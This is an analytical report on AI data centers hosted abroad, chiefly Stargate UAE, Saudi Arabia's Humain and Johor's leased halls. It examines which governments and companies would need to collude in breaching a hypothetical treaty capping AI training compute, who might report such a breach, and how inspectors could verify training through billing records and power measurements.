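# AI data centers hosted in third countries: who would have to collude in a treaty breach, and who might report it

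## What foreign hosting of AI data centers involves

Third-country hosting means running an AI developer's work in a data center outside the country where the developer is headquartered. A data center is a building or campus full of computer chips, with the power supply and cooling they need. Training one of the largest AI models takes tens of thousands of specialized chips or more. American companies are now building large data centers in the Gulf, and both American and Chinese companies rent capacity in Southeast Asia. Researchers have drafted international agreements that would cap the computing anyone may use to train a model, but none is in force.

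If a treaty restricting AI training came into force, a company that broke it in its own data center at home would share the secret with its own staff and perhaps its own government. A breach in a foreign-hosted data center would involve more parties who could take part, know about it or report it: the host government, the operator (the company that runs the site or sells its computing power), the developer, the developer's home government and the chip supplier. These parties want different things and answer to different authorities. That might make a breach harder to keep quiet, or it might only mean that the developer has more people to pay off.

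### Who does what at Stargate UAE

Nearly all of these parties can be identified at Stargate UAE, a data center under construction near Abu Dhabi for OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) distinguishes Stargate UAE from the UAE-US AI Campus, a larger project it is often confused with. The campus is a master plan for up to 5 gigawatts (GW) of data centers on about 26 square kilometers. Stargate UAE is its first phase, at 1 GW, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. The later phases are still only planned.

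According to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), an announcement on the UAE president's website (mohamedbinzayed.ae), the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 builds the cluster, while OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle operate it. Sources differ slightly on what G42 pays for. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that G42 is funding the whole project. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Commits to Giant U.A.E. Data Center in Global Expansion*, a summary of a press report, says that G42 is funding the construction of the buildings, which is a smaller commitment because the chips in an AI data center usually cost more than the buildings. ALEC, a contractor owned by the Investment Corporation of Dubai, does some of the construction work.

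Ownership of the chips is even less clear. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group's directory of large data centers, lists G42 as the "likely" owner and OpenAI as the user. It also mentions reported export agreements under which G42, Oracle or both could acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Oracle may therefore own some of the chips, but public sources don't establish whether it does. Ownership affects who might report a breach, because an owner could lose hardware and export permissions if the breach were discovered.

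OpenAI is both developer and co-operator here. Oracle rents out computing and OpenAI makes models, so presumably Oracle keeps the machines running and OpenAI decides what runs on them, though this is a guess. OpenAI may not be the only beneficiary. Reuters reported in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* that Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, claimed the finished cluster could connect every UAE government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. That work is inference, which means using a finished model to answer requests, and most proposals to limit training would not restrict it. A forbidden training run at such a site would therefore take place alongside a lot of permitted work.

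The host government supplies land, permission and protection. In the UAE, it also has close ties to the builder, G42, which the country's national security adviser controls. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the partnership as "in coordination with the U.S. government". Reuters reported that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology. Nvidia supplies the chips, Cisco provides networking and security equipment, and the Japanese investment group SoftBank is also a partner. The United States, as the home government, keeps leverage after the data centers open because the UAE's access to advanced US chips without individual licenses lasts only until about April 2027, according to The National.

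### Is any of it running?

The first 200 megawatts (MW) of the Stargate data center campus in the UAE were probably not yet online as of mid-November 2026. In February the contractor said that the structures for them were up and that mechanical and electrical work was well under way, according to Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*. In May the UAE's ambassador to Washington said that a first batch of advanced chips had arrived and that the 200 MW would come online "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). By late October The National could report only that the first phase was going ahead and that its progress was unclear.

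Epoch AI updated its entry on November 18 and still listed the site as under construction, with 0 MW running. The entry also projects that the first two buildings will become operational on December 1, 2026, though it is worded as if this had already happened. The projection is based partly on how fast a similar data center in Ajman was being built. The 0 MW figure may be out of date, because Epoch AI's newest satellite image of the site is from November 2025, and a first hall could have started up since then without appearing in the directory.

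Iran's war with the United States and Israel has changed the plan for the rest of the campus. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video that identified Stargate UAE as a potential target. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the 5 GW project, and four of them expected a network of sites across the country instead of one campus. Officials were considering putting some facilities underground and the most sensitive ones, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

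The threat of missile attacks complicates AI agreements, even though it has nothing to do with them. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes data centers as "costly to conceal", which helps inspectors. But a host under missile attack now has good reason to bury its data centers and say little about where they are. A dishonest host would do the same, so these measures alone don't show that a host is breaching an agreement.

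### Why developers go abroad

Most accounts put electricity first. About 2,300 GW of projects are waiting to connect to the US grid, according to The National, and a new AI campus can wait years for power. That figure somewhat overstates the shortage, because most of the projects are power plants and batteries, many of which will never be built. Brookings also notes that, even with these delays, the United States is among the fastest countries in the world at getting power to new projects. Local opposition may limit construction as much as the grid does. Some US counties already have moratoriums on new data centers, and some states are considering them.

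The Gulf does not have gigawatts of spare power either. Data centers used about 3 of the 173 terawatt-hours of electricity that the UAE consumed in 2025. Stargate UAE at full load would use almost three times as much as all those data centers combined, and the full campus would add a quarter to national consumption. The UAE's advantage is that it can build quickly, because state-backed companies plan the power plants, the transmission lines and much of the demand together. One project under way combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with batteries to supply 1 GW around the clock from 2027, and another 1 GW gas plant is being built specifically for data centers.

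Capital is the other attraction. Several leading developers depend on private investors, and Gulf states can invest sovereign wealth directly in the infrastructure. Training, the activity that the parties to an agreement would most want to limit, is also easier to move abroad than inference. A model that answers users in real time works better close to them, but a training run can take place almost anywhere with enough chips and power.

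Chinese developers rent machines in third countries mainly because the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. There they can use chips that they would struggle to import.

Much of that renting happens in Southeast Asia, where the usual arrangement is very different from Abu Dhabi's. In Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, private data-center companies build the halls and lease them. A cloud company may fill a hall with servers and sell the computing power, or a large tenant may install its own machines. The tenants include American cloud companies and Chinese firms such as ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The host government grants permits and power connections and hopes for investment, but it usually does not control the landlord.

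The two patterns differ in who would share a secret. In the Gulf, a state-backed company hosts an American developer, so there are few parties, all of them large, and the developer's home government also licenses the chips. In Johor, there may be a landlord, a cloud company and a tenant, linked only by contracts. If the tenant is Chinese, its home government is China's, but the US government controls the chips. Two rival outside governments then have an interest in what happens in the building.

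### What would count as a breach

No law limits AI training, so it helps to work from a specific proposed limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) offer a full draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI is a nonprofit that regards AI much smarter than people as a threat to human survival. Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress toward such systems and enforces the halt with measures including inspections and whistleblowers. They concede that the political will for it does not exist.

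The draft measures training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations by a computer, added up over the whole run. Its numerical limits are these:

- Training runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need the coalition's approval, and the coalition monitors them. Smaller runs are free.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. An H100 is an Nvidia chip that serves as the common unit for comparing AI hardware, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

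These thresholds are strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues argue that caution is warranted because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they expect negotiators to revisit the thresholds.

A forbidden run could use only a small part of a large foreign site's capacity. Epoch AI projects that the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE will hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100s. If the chips do 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, as the MIRI draft assumes in its cost estimates, they could in principle perform 10^24 operations in a little over an hour. A hundredth of the chips would need less than five days. Real runs lose some speed when the work is spread over so many machines. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep unmonitored, would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations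 but would pass 10^22 in about a week.

Under the MIRI numbers, a breach at Abu Dhabi could take a few days on a small part of a publicly known site, without secret halls or an unusual electricity bill. If negotiators set the ceiling a thousand times higher, at 10^27, a run that exceeded it would occupy the entire first 200 MW for more than six weeks, and many more people would have to ignore it.

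### Colluding, telling, and being forgiven

Collusion here means any cooperation between parties to carry out a breach or hide it, even without a meeting or a signed agreement. An operator that notices an unusual training run and keeps quiet because the customer is lucrative is colluding. Defection is a colluding party's decision to report the breach to an outside authority. Leniency is a reduced or canceled punishment that the authority may offer to a party that took part and then came forward, usually only to the first to do so.

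In a familiar example, four cement makers form a price-fixing cartel, secretly agreeing to raise their prices together. All four earn more while the secret holds, and the competition authority struggles to prove the agreement because the evidence is in the firms' own files. The authority therefore promises that the first firm to confess and hand over its files will pay no fine, while the other three pay in full. Each firm now has to worry that a partner may already be confessing, as well as about the law. The others can try to keep a nervous member quiet by giving it some of their customers, a favor known as a side payment.

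A breach at a foreign-hosted data center would in some ways resemble the case of the four cement makers. The participants would hold most of the evidence, and each could expose the others. But the cement makers are much alike, and one authority can fine any of them. A host government is a sovereign state, which nobody can fine in the same way, and the developer may need its goodwill for years. Under the MIRI draft, the governing council would start with two members, the United States and China. Anyone at Stargate UAE who wanted to report OpenAI would therefore be reporting to a body on which OpenAI's home government holds one of the two seats.

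## How separate host, operator and developer are in practice

A host government, an operator and a developer can report one another only if they make their decisions separately. If the host government controls the operator, or the operator is also the developer, a site has fewer possible informers than the list of partners suggests.

### Who runs data centers outside the United States

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to find out who operates 775 data center projects outside the United States. Between April and September 2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centers, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. Where Perplexity found nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases. They reviewed every entry by hand and found projects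 in 123 countries, with $360 billion in existing and planned investment.

A company counted as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services there, but not if it supplied only money or hardware.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
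| Company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Company from another country | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

The operator comes from a different country than the host in projects that make up about half or more of the investment. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a preprint by Richardson and colleagues, puts the foreign-operated share of investment at about 53%, but that figure includes Chinese companies running data centers inside China. A table in the preprint gives Chinese companies only 1% of investment outside China, which lowers the foreign-operated share to about 49% if every unidentified operator is local. If all of them are foreign, the share is 85%. US companies run less than a fifth of the projects, but these account for nearly half of the investment because they are the expensive ones. The results do not cover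 tenants, so they can't show how often the operator and the developer are the same company.

The researchers could not identify an operator from public sources for more than half of the projects. Some of these projects were only planned, and planned data centers often have no announced operator yet.

The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before Saudi Arabia's state AI company, Humain, existed and before OpenAI announced Stargate UAE. They also use investment as a proxy for computing power, which is imprecise because construction costs differ between countries, large buyers get discounts, and many projects disclosed no figure. Because the search was for "sovereign compute" projects, the sample may also include too few data centers like those in Johor that private landlords built for Chinese tenants, though roughly a third of its projects are private.

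### State ownership in the Gulf

At Stargate UAE, the host government and the builder are hard to tell apart. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both G42, which is building the site, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund that has invested in OpenAI, the developer using it. G42 helped found MGX in 2024, according to *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, attended MGX's board meeting in October 2026, according to *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s third board meeting of 2026* (2026), a report from WAM, the UAE's state news agency.

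Moving assets between companies may change little under these conditions. G42 told the CSIS researchers that it had sold its holdings in ByteDance and two other Chinese technology companies in November 2023 to reassure the United States. Bloomberg later reported that the holdings had gone to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company that the national security adviser oversees. If that is right, he remained in charge of the holdings after the sale.

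MGX has joined large funding rounds for three competing developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI (Observer, *Humain CEO Tareq Amin Injects $3B Into Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026). xAI has since merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX, in which MGX also holds shares. MGX gained about $20 billion from Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 (Varghese, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, 2026). Judan, another company that Sheikh Tahnoon heads, agreed in March to buy 50.1% of Alpha Wave Global, a Miami asset manager that has also invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX (Semafor, *Abu Dhabi’s Judan buys major stake in US AI investor*, 2026).

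None of this amounts to control of a developer. EnterpriseAM, a Middle Eastern business news service, reports that no Gulf investor holds 5% of Anthropic, the stake that would require disclosure. Ludlow, Torrence and colleagues report in *OpenAI in talks with UAE funds, BlackRock for $30 billion funding round* that UAE funds have discussed investing up to $10 billion in OpenAI's next round. The full $10 billion would supply a third of the round but buy only about 0.7% of the company at the planned valuation of $1.4 trillion. Abu Dhabi's influence over OpenAI would come less from its votes than from OpenAI's need for more money later.

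Saudi Arabia's arrangement is simpler. The Public Investment Fund, the country's sovereign wealth fund, owns 51% of Humain. Aramco, the national oil company, owns the other 49% after a deal that closed in November, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). The state controls both shareholders, so Aramco's stake does not make Humain more independent. In EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026), the consultant Jesse Marks says that, on a cautious reading, the deal only moves financial risk between state-controlled institutions.

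Humain also owns a small part of its main foreign partner. HUMAIN (2025) announced that it and xAI plan to design, build and operate data centers in Saudi Arabia together, including one of at least 500 megawatts. In January 2026 Humain invested $3 billion in xAI, and the holding later became SpaceX shares, according to IT-Online's *Saudi’s Humain ploughs $3bn into xAI* (2026). An Azerbaijani news report, haqqin.az's *Саудовцы вложат миллиарды в стартап Маска*, puts the stake at 0.24% of SpaceX. That is negligible for SpaceX but a large investment for Humain. By comparison, Aramco paid $2.6 billion in cash, plus other assets, for 49% of Humain itself.

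### American owners in the Gulf and private landlords in Johor

Amazon runs its own data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, and neither government controls the company. If Amazon trained its own model there, it would be both operator and developer, and the host government would be the only other party. If another developer rented the machines, there would be three separate parties.

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*, puts Microsoft's investment in the UAE at $15.2 billion. But the main developer of Microsoft's AI data centers there is a local company, Khazna, according to CSIS. As of 2021, G42 owned 60% of Khazna and the state telecom company e& owned the rest. Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 and has a seat on its board, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*, which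 relays a Bloomberg report. So a Gulf data center that carries an American company's name may still have a landlord with ties to the state.

Johor's landlords are usually independent of the Malaysian government, but a purchase could tie one to another state. Abu Dhabi's MGX has considered a multibillion-dollar deal for DayOne, a data center operator with large sites in Johor, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi's MGX weighs multi-billion deal for data centre operator DayOne*. If a deal gave MGX control, a foreign government's security adviser would have influence over the landlord.

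The table below counts a party as independent if no other party at the site can order it to keep quiet. A government and a company it controls count as one party, but parties linked only by a minority shareholding still count separately. The table leaves out the home government and the chip supplier because neither runs anything at the site.

| Ownership pattern | Example | Parties at the site | Independent decision-makers |
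|---|---|---|---|
| State-linked builder, foreign operators | Stargate UAE | UAE government, G42, Oracle, OpenAI | 3 (the government and G42 count as one) |
| State-owned company and developer run the site together | Humain and xAI's planned site | Saudi government, Humain, xAI | 2 (the government and Humain count as one) |
| US company owns and runs the site | Amazon in the UAE or Bahrain | Host government, Amazon, sometimes a separate developer | 2, or 3 with a separate developer |
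| Private landlord, foreign tenant | Johor | Malaysian government, landlord, often a cloud company, tenant | 4, or 3 without a cloud company |

These are upper limits. Oracle and OpenAI, for example, also work together on data centers in the United States, and Oracle might hesitate to report such a large customer. Independent parties may also be unaware of a breach. Malaysia's government, for instance, may not know what a tenant in Johor is training.

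### What each party could gain or lose

The developer gains most from a breach because it ends up with the stronger model. If the breach became known, the developer could lose the site's computing power, its customers in the region and its access to Gulf investors. xAI, for instance, would risk a plan to deploy its Grok models across Saudi Arabia. But a developer may have little of its own money in the site. At Stargate UAE, for example, G42 pays for at least the buildings.

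An operator's gain from a breach is mostly ordinary revenue, perhaps with a premium for not asking questions. Amazon and Oracle sell computing power around the world and would risk their standing in all those markets for one customer's training run. A landlord in Johor may have one large tenant and a building that is useful for little else. In the 775-project data, 30% of Malaysian projects had reported setbacks, compared with 12% overall. Setbacks include delays and cancellations as well as trouble finding customers, so this is weak evidence that landlords struggle to find tenants, but one who had struggled would probably be slow to report the tenant they found.

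Since November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department has required licenses for advanced chips going to data centers anywhere in the world that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026). An operator could now lose its chip supply because of a Chinese tenant, which gives it a reason to hide the tenant's breach, but also a reason to disown the tenant before anyone else finds out.

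Chips are probably the largest stake for the Gulf governments. Almost all of the UAE's supply comes from Nvidia, and chips from its US rivals AMD and Qualcomm need the same US approval, according to EnterpriseAM. Without these chips, the data halls at the campus near Abu Dhabi would be empty. The campus should cost more than $30 billion, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*. The UAE could also damage its alliance with the United States, which includes American security commitments, military bases and a UAE pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the US.

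Once a site is running, the host has leverage of its own. Moving a large data center is slow and expensive, so a host can press for concessions during a diplomatic dispute, as Brookings warns. Local law may also let it demand data from the companies or make them change how they operate. In a breach, a host could use these powers to uncover a forbidden run or to demand more in return for ignoring it. But its leverage weakens as the chips age, because a site that trains the largest models needs newer ones every few years and the United States controls the supply.

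The home government might not want to know about a breach either. AI companies account for much of the US stock market's strength, and the UAE is a large investor in them, as EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) points out. An Abu Dhabi company also bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, in a $500 million deal, and Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) links the venture to G42's royal owner. Democratic lawmakers have questioned whether the purchase influenced chip approvals. Their party takes control of Congress in January 2027, so Congress would be more hostile to a breach in the UAE than it would have been a year earlier.

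### How the war and the tax threat change the stakes

Iranian attacks have made Gulf sites less valuable. After the March strikes on Amazon's data centers, Iranian missiles hit its sites in Bahrain again in July, according to Just Security. In September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its UAE zones. The Just Security article also uses an economic model by two of its authors. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States. In the model, a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States, assuming a six-month delay, 10% higher construction costs apart from the computers, and war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending a year.

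A developer has less reason to protect a site that missiles may destroy anyway. The host's incentives are harder to judge. It has more reason to report a breach that Washington would want to know about, because it depends more on American protection, but it also depends more on the foreign tenants that stayed, which is a reason to keep quiet. If a site could not show inspectors its records, there would be a believable excuse.

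President Trump added another uncertainty on November 20, 2026, when he threatened "a tremendous tax" on US companies that build data centers abroad. He said he had not yet told his staff (WFTV/Associated Press, *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*). He gave no rate or timetable and named no legal authority, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax (IBTimes UK, *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres*, 2026). Riehl's *Trump doesn’t want US data centres built in Canada* reports that Jaxson Khan, a former Canadian policy adviser, expects the idea to "blow over" once the big technology companies lobby against it.

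If the tax became law, it would most clearly apply to sites like Amazon's. It might not apply to Stargate UAE, because G42 is building it, or to data centers that Humain owns. American developers could then avoid the tax by renting from state-linked companies, which would put the host and operator under the same control at more sites. Even the threat of the tax may weaken a host's loyalty, because a host that expects its American tenant to leave soon has less reason to help it hide a breach.

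### Two readings of shared ownership

Shared ownership could discourage reporting. If the UAE reported a forbidden OpenAI run at Stargate UAE, it would hurt OpenAI, in which its fund MGX has invested, and embarrass another company that its security adviser chairs. The sums are large enough to matter, since MGX's gain on Anthropic alone is about two-thirds of the campus's expected minimum cost. But MGX has also invested in OpenAI's rivals, which might win customers if OpenAI were disgraced. That would reduce MGX's loss, unless the scandal hurt the whole industry. MGX's board has also discussed selling some of the fund's holdings, which would leave it with less to lose.

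The same ties could instead give the US government more leverage over every party. Abu Dhabi and Riyadh own shares in American companies, and American courts have jurisdiction over those assets. US companies had some role in 93% of the AI investment that Richardson and colleagues recorded, and every AI project with known chips used American designs. G42 may become even more closely tied to the US. Its license-free access to chips ends in April 2027 unless it becomes a US company or Washington renews its approval, and it has held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. Nobody outside the US government seems to know what "becoming a US company" would require. If American investors took control, G42 would no longer count as part of the UAE government. Stargate UAE would then have four independent decision-makers instead of three, but three of the four would be American.

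Washington might be reluctant to cut off Abu Dhabi's chip supply. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake both own part of G42, have influence in Washington and want G42 to keep receiving chips. If Washington did cut off the supply, American developers could also lose Abu Dhabi as one of their largest investors.

Which of the two readings is right depends mostly on whether the home government is in on the breach. If OpenAI were hiding a run from Washington, officials could press the UAE, G42, Oracle and OpenAI at the same time, and each would have to worry that another would talk first. If Washington had quietly approved the run, the same pressure would keep them all silent, and three independent decision-makers would act much like one. With a Chinese tenant in Johor, two rival governments would be involved, and neither could easily silence everyone at the site.

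## Which breaches would need the host or the operator

A party can report a breach only if it knows about it, and it can prevent one only if the breach depends on its help. A host government, an operator or a developer can stand in one of three relations to a breach:

- A party must act if the breach cannot happen without something it does, such as issuing a permit or starting a training run.
- A party would learn of the breach if it has no part to play but would find out in the ordinary course of its work.
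- A party could remain ignorant if the breach could begin and end without its noticing.

A party that must act for the breach to happen is colluding from the start, unless the others have deceived it about what it is helping with. A party that would only learn of the breach colludes if it then keeps quiet. A party that could remain unaware of the breach has nothing to report.

The table below applies these relations to five breaches at a site where the host, the operator and the developer are separate. The entries are inferences from each party's ordinary work.

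| Breach | Host government | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large undeclared site | Must act | Must act | Could remain ignorant if it only rents machines there |
| Forbidden training run at a declared site | Could remain ignorant | Could remain ignorant of a short run; would probably notice one that fills the site for weeks | Must act |
| False declaration | Could remain ignorant if a company supplied the false information | Must act if the false information is about chips or rental hours | Must act if the false information is about models or training |
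| Refusal of inspectors | Must act if it keeps them out of the country; otherwise would learn | Must act if it keeps them out of the building; otherwise would learn | Could remain ignorant unless it withholds its own records |
| Removal of chips from a site | Could remain ignorant if the chips stay in the country | Must act, or would learn if someone else removes them | Would learn if it owns or rents the chips |

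Only a large undeclared site would clearly need the cooperation of both the host and the operator. It needs land, permits and a grid connection, and a host that had joined the agreement would probably also submit the list of declared sites. The developer might not know that the site was missing from the list.

Refusing entry to inspectors is the one breach that cannot stay secret, because the inspectors know about it at once. An informer could still tell them what the refusal was meant to protect. If an operator kept inspectors out, the host would soon have to either enforce their right of entry or side with the operator.

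Removing chips matters because inspectors would rely heavily on counting them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe inspectors who count the chips at each data center and install cameras, mainly to make sure declared chips do not leave. They expect tracking chips from the factory onward to work better than searching for secret data centers. An operator would notice missing chips quickly because they would stop earning rent.

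### What an operator can observe

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist and six co-authors, developed the idea that operators could watch over developers. It compared cloud companies to banks, which have to identify their customers and keep records of their activity. An operator could likewise keep records, check what its customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules. The proposal was mainly about domestic regulation. It built on a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that told US cloud companies to report foreign customers' training runs above 10^26 operations.

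Heim and colleagues used interviews with six cloud companies and the privacy policies of several more to work out what operators already know. To bill customers, an operator records who they are, which chips they rent and for how long. It also measures power use and the traffic between machines to keep the site running, and some operators record how hard each chip is working. A customer might give a false identity but can hardly alter the billing records.

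Operators do not normally look at a customer's code or training data, and their contracts usually forbid it. An operator therefore can't ordinarily tell which model a customer is training, what data the customer is using or what the model is for. Some newer chips have security features that might one day let a customer prove such facts without revealing anything else, but Heim and colleagues found that nobody had fully tested this.

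Inspectors could use the billing records to calculate the total operations a customer could have performed. They would multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the rental time and the share of peak speed the chips reach in practice (their utilization). For example, a customer that rented 750 H100s for a week could not have reached 10^24 operations even at full speed. The total is only an upper limit on the size of any single training run, since the same hours could have gone into one large run or a hundred small ones. It also covers only one operator's machines, so inspectors would need to combine the records of several operators to see everything a developer was doing.

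A landlord in Johor that leases out an empty hall knows less than a cloud company, because it only meters the electricity and controls the doors. The tenant or the cloud company has the other records. At Stargate UAE, OpenAI is both the developer and a co-operator, so inspectors would want the usage records from Oracle. Heim and colleagues anticipated this problem and argued that a company using its own machines should have the same duties as one that rents them out.

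### What a host government can observe

A host government knows more about the building than about the computing inside it. It issues the building permit, its customs service clears imported chips, and its grid supplies the electricity. A large AI data center uses so much power that it often has its own substation or a power plant next door, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper.

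Water use can be another sign of a data center. Evaporative cooling uses about 1,800 to 2,900 liters an hour for each megawatt, according to figures that Baker and colleagues cite. A 200 MW site cooled this way would use roughly 360,000 to 580,000 liters an hour. But some data centers use chillers, which need more electricity and almost no water, so low water use does not rule out a data center.

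Some hosts also collect reports from data centers. The European Union requires those with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use and data traffic each year. These reports help inspectors find sites missing from a list, but annual totals would not show what a developer did on a particular weekend.

Foreign governments can also tell roughly how large a data center is from satellite images. Its size reveals little about its use, because the same chips can do many kinds of work, as Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Once a site is running, a host that does not control the operator may know little more about how the site is used than a foreign government with good satellites, unless the host demands the operator's records. Abu Dhabi is better placed to find out because of its ties to G42, although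 Oracle and OpenAI run the machines.

### How long a forbidden run would take

Whether the host or the operator would notice a forbidden run depends largely on how long it lasts. The table below shows how long three groups of chips would take to reach three compute totals. The MIRI draft requires approval for runs starting at 10^22 FLOP and prohibits runs above 10^24. The total in the last column is the reporting threshold from the 2023 executive order.

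| Chips | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 GB300s | 5 minutes | 8 hours | 33 days |
| 750 H100s | 9 hours | 39 days | 11 years |
| 16 H100s | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |

The GB300 is a later and faster Nvidia chip than the H100. The calculation assumes 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization, with peak speeds of about 0.99 × 10^15 operations per second for an H100 and 2.5 × 10^15 for a GB300. For 750 H100s, this gives:

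750 × 0.99 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations per second

10^24 operations would then take about 3.4 million seconds, or 39 days.

Other assumptions and practical delays would change these times considerably, but they would not turn eight hours into months. The MIRI draft's assumptions about chip speed would make every time in the table 60% shorter, so 16 H100s would need about two years instead of five. An example in *Governing Through the Cloud* implies a slower H100, which would make the H100 times more than 50% longer. Real projects also need test runs and restarts, and a small model does not spread efficiently over 35,000 chips, so the five-minute figure is only theoretical.

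A site with 35,000 GB300s would have about a third of the computing power that Epoch AI projects for the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE. A developer there could exceed the MIRI ceiling in a working day without help from the host. The operator would have to supply the machines, but it would do that for any customer and might not know the run was forbidden.

An eight-hour run of 10^24 FLOP would also be hard for inspectors to rule out. It takes only about 1% of a month, so they would have to account for about 99% of the site's computing time that month. If the ceiling were 10^27 FLOP, much rougher records would be enough, because the same site would need about 11 months of uninterrupted computing to reach it.

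The host government would be involved in a large undeclared site before any training started. It is very unlikely to connect a site that draws tens of megawatts to the grid, or let tens of thousands of chips through customs, without asking what they are for. It might not know at first that the operator had not declared the site, but it could find out by comparing the list of declared sites with its own permits and power contracts. A host that never made this comparison would be hard to distinguish from one that was colluding.

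The host's involvement is less certain at smaller sites. A cluster of 750 H100s needs roughly a megawatt, which is a lot for an office building but not for a factory. Under the MIRI draft, an unmonitored cluster of this size would itself be a breach. The operator would have to take part, but the host might not know. At the draft's limit of 16 H100s, a training run to 10^24 FLOP would take so long that the chips would be out of date before it finished.

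### Telling training from other work

An operator could notice even a short forbidden run if it could tell training apart from the other work on its machines. Heim and colleagues thought this was probably feasible for the largest runs, which keep thousands of chips steadily busy and exchanging data in regular patterns. They cited a classifier that had identified the type of AI model with 95% accuracy across more than 3,000 jobs. But they warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

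Two 2026 studies tested the idea on AI chips. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used measurements that chips already report, such as power, temperature and clock speed. They collected data from 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 that did not involve machine learning. The method needs no extra hardware, and it works well when nobody is trying to evade detection. Its weakness for inspectors is that the operator controls the software that reports the measurements.

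Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by measuring the electricity directly. They clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. Training was recognizable mainly by the optimizer update, the step in which the computer adjusts the model after processing some data. This step leaves a pattern in the power draw that inference lacks.

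That result is strong for one chip, but it does not show that the method would work across a whole data center. The models were small, with 4 to 21 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the software had more trouble recognizing some training when the researchers disguised it as inference. If the 3% error rate held at a site with 35,000 chips, the software would misread about 1,000 of them in any five-second period. Longer recordings and comparisons between chips would presumably reduce the errors. Inspectors would also need physical access and probably a permanent presence, which the host and the operator would have to allow.

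A single meter for the whole data center would be much simpler to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a method for finding a large training run in such a meter's readings, but it uses simulated power data. If the method worked in practice, a host could learn about training from the electricity supply, without the operator's help. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) gives a way to calculate an upper limit on undeclared computing from a power reading, but leaves open how tight such limits can be.

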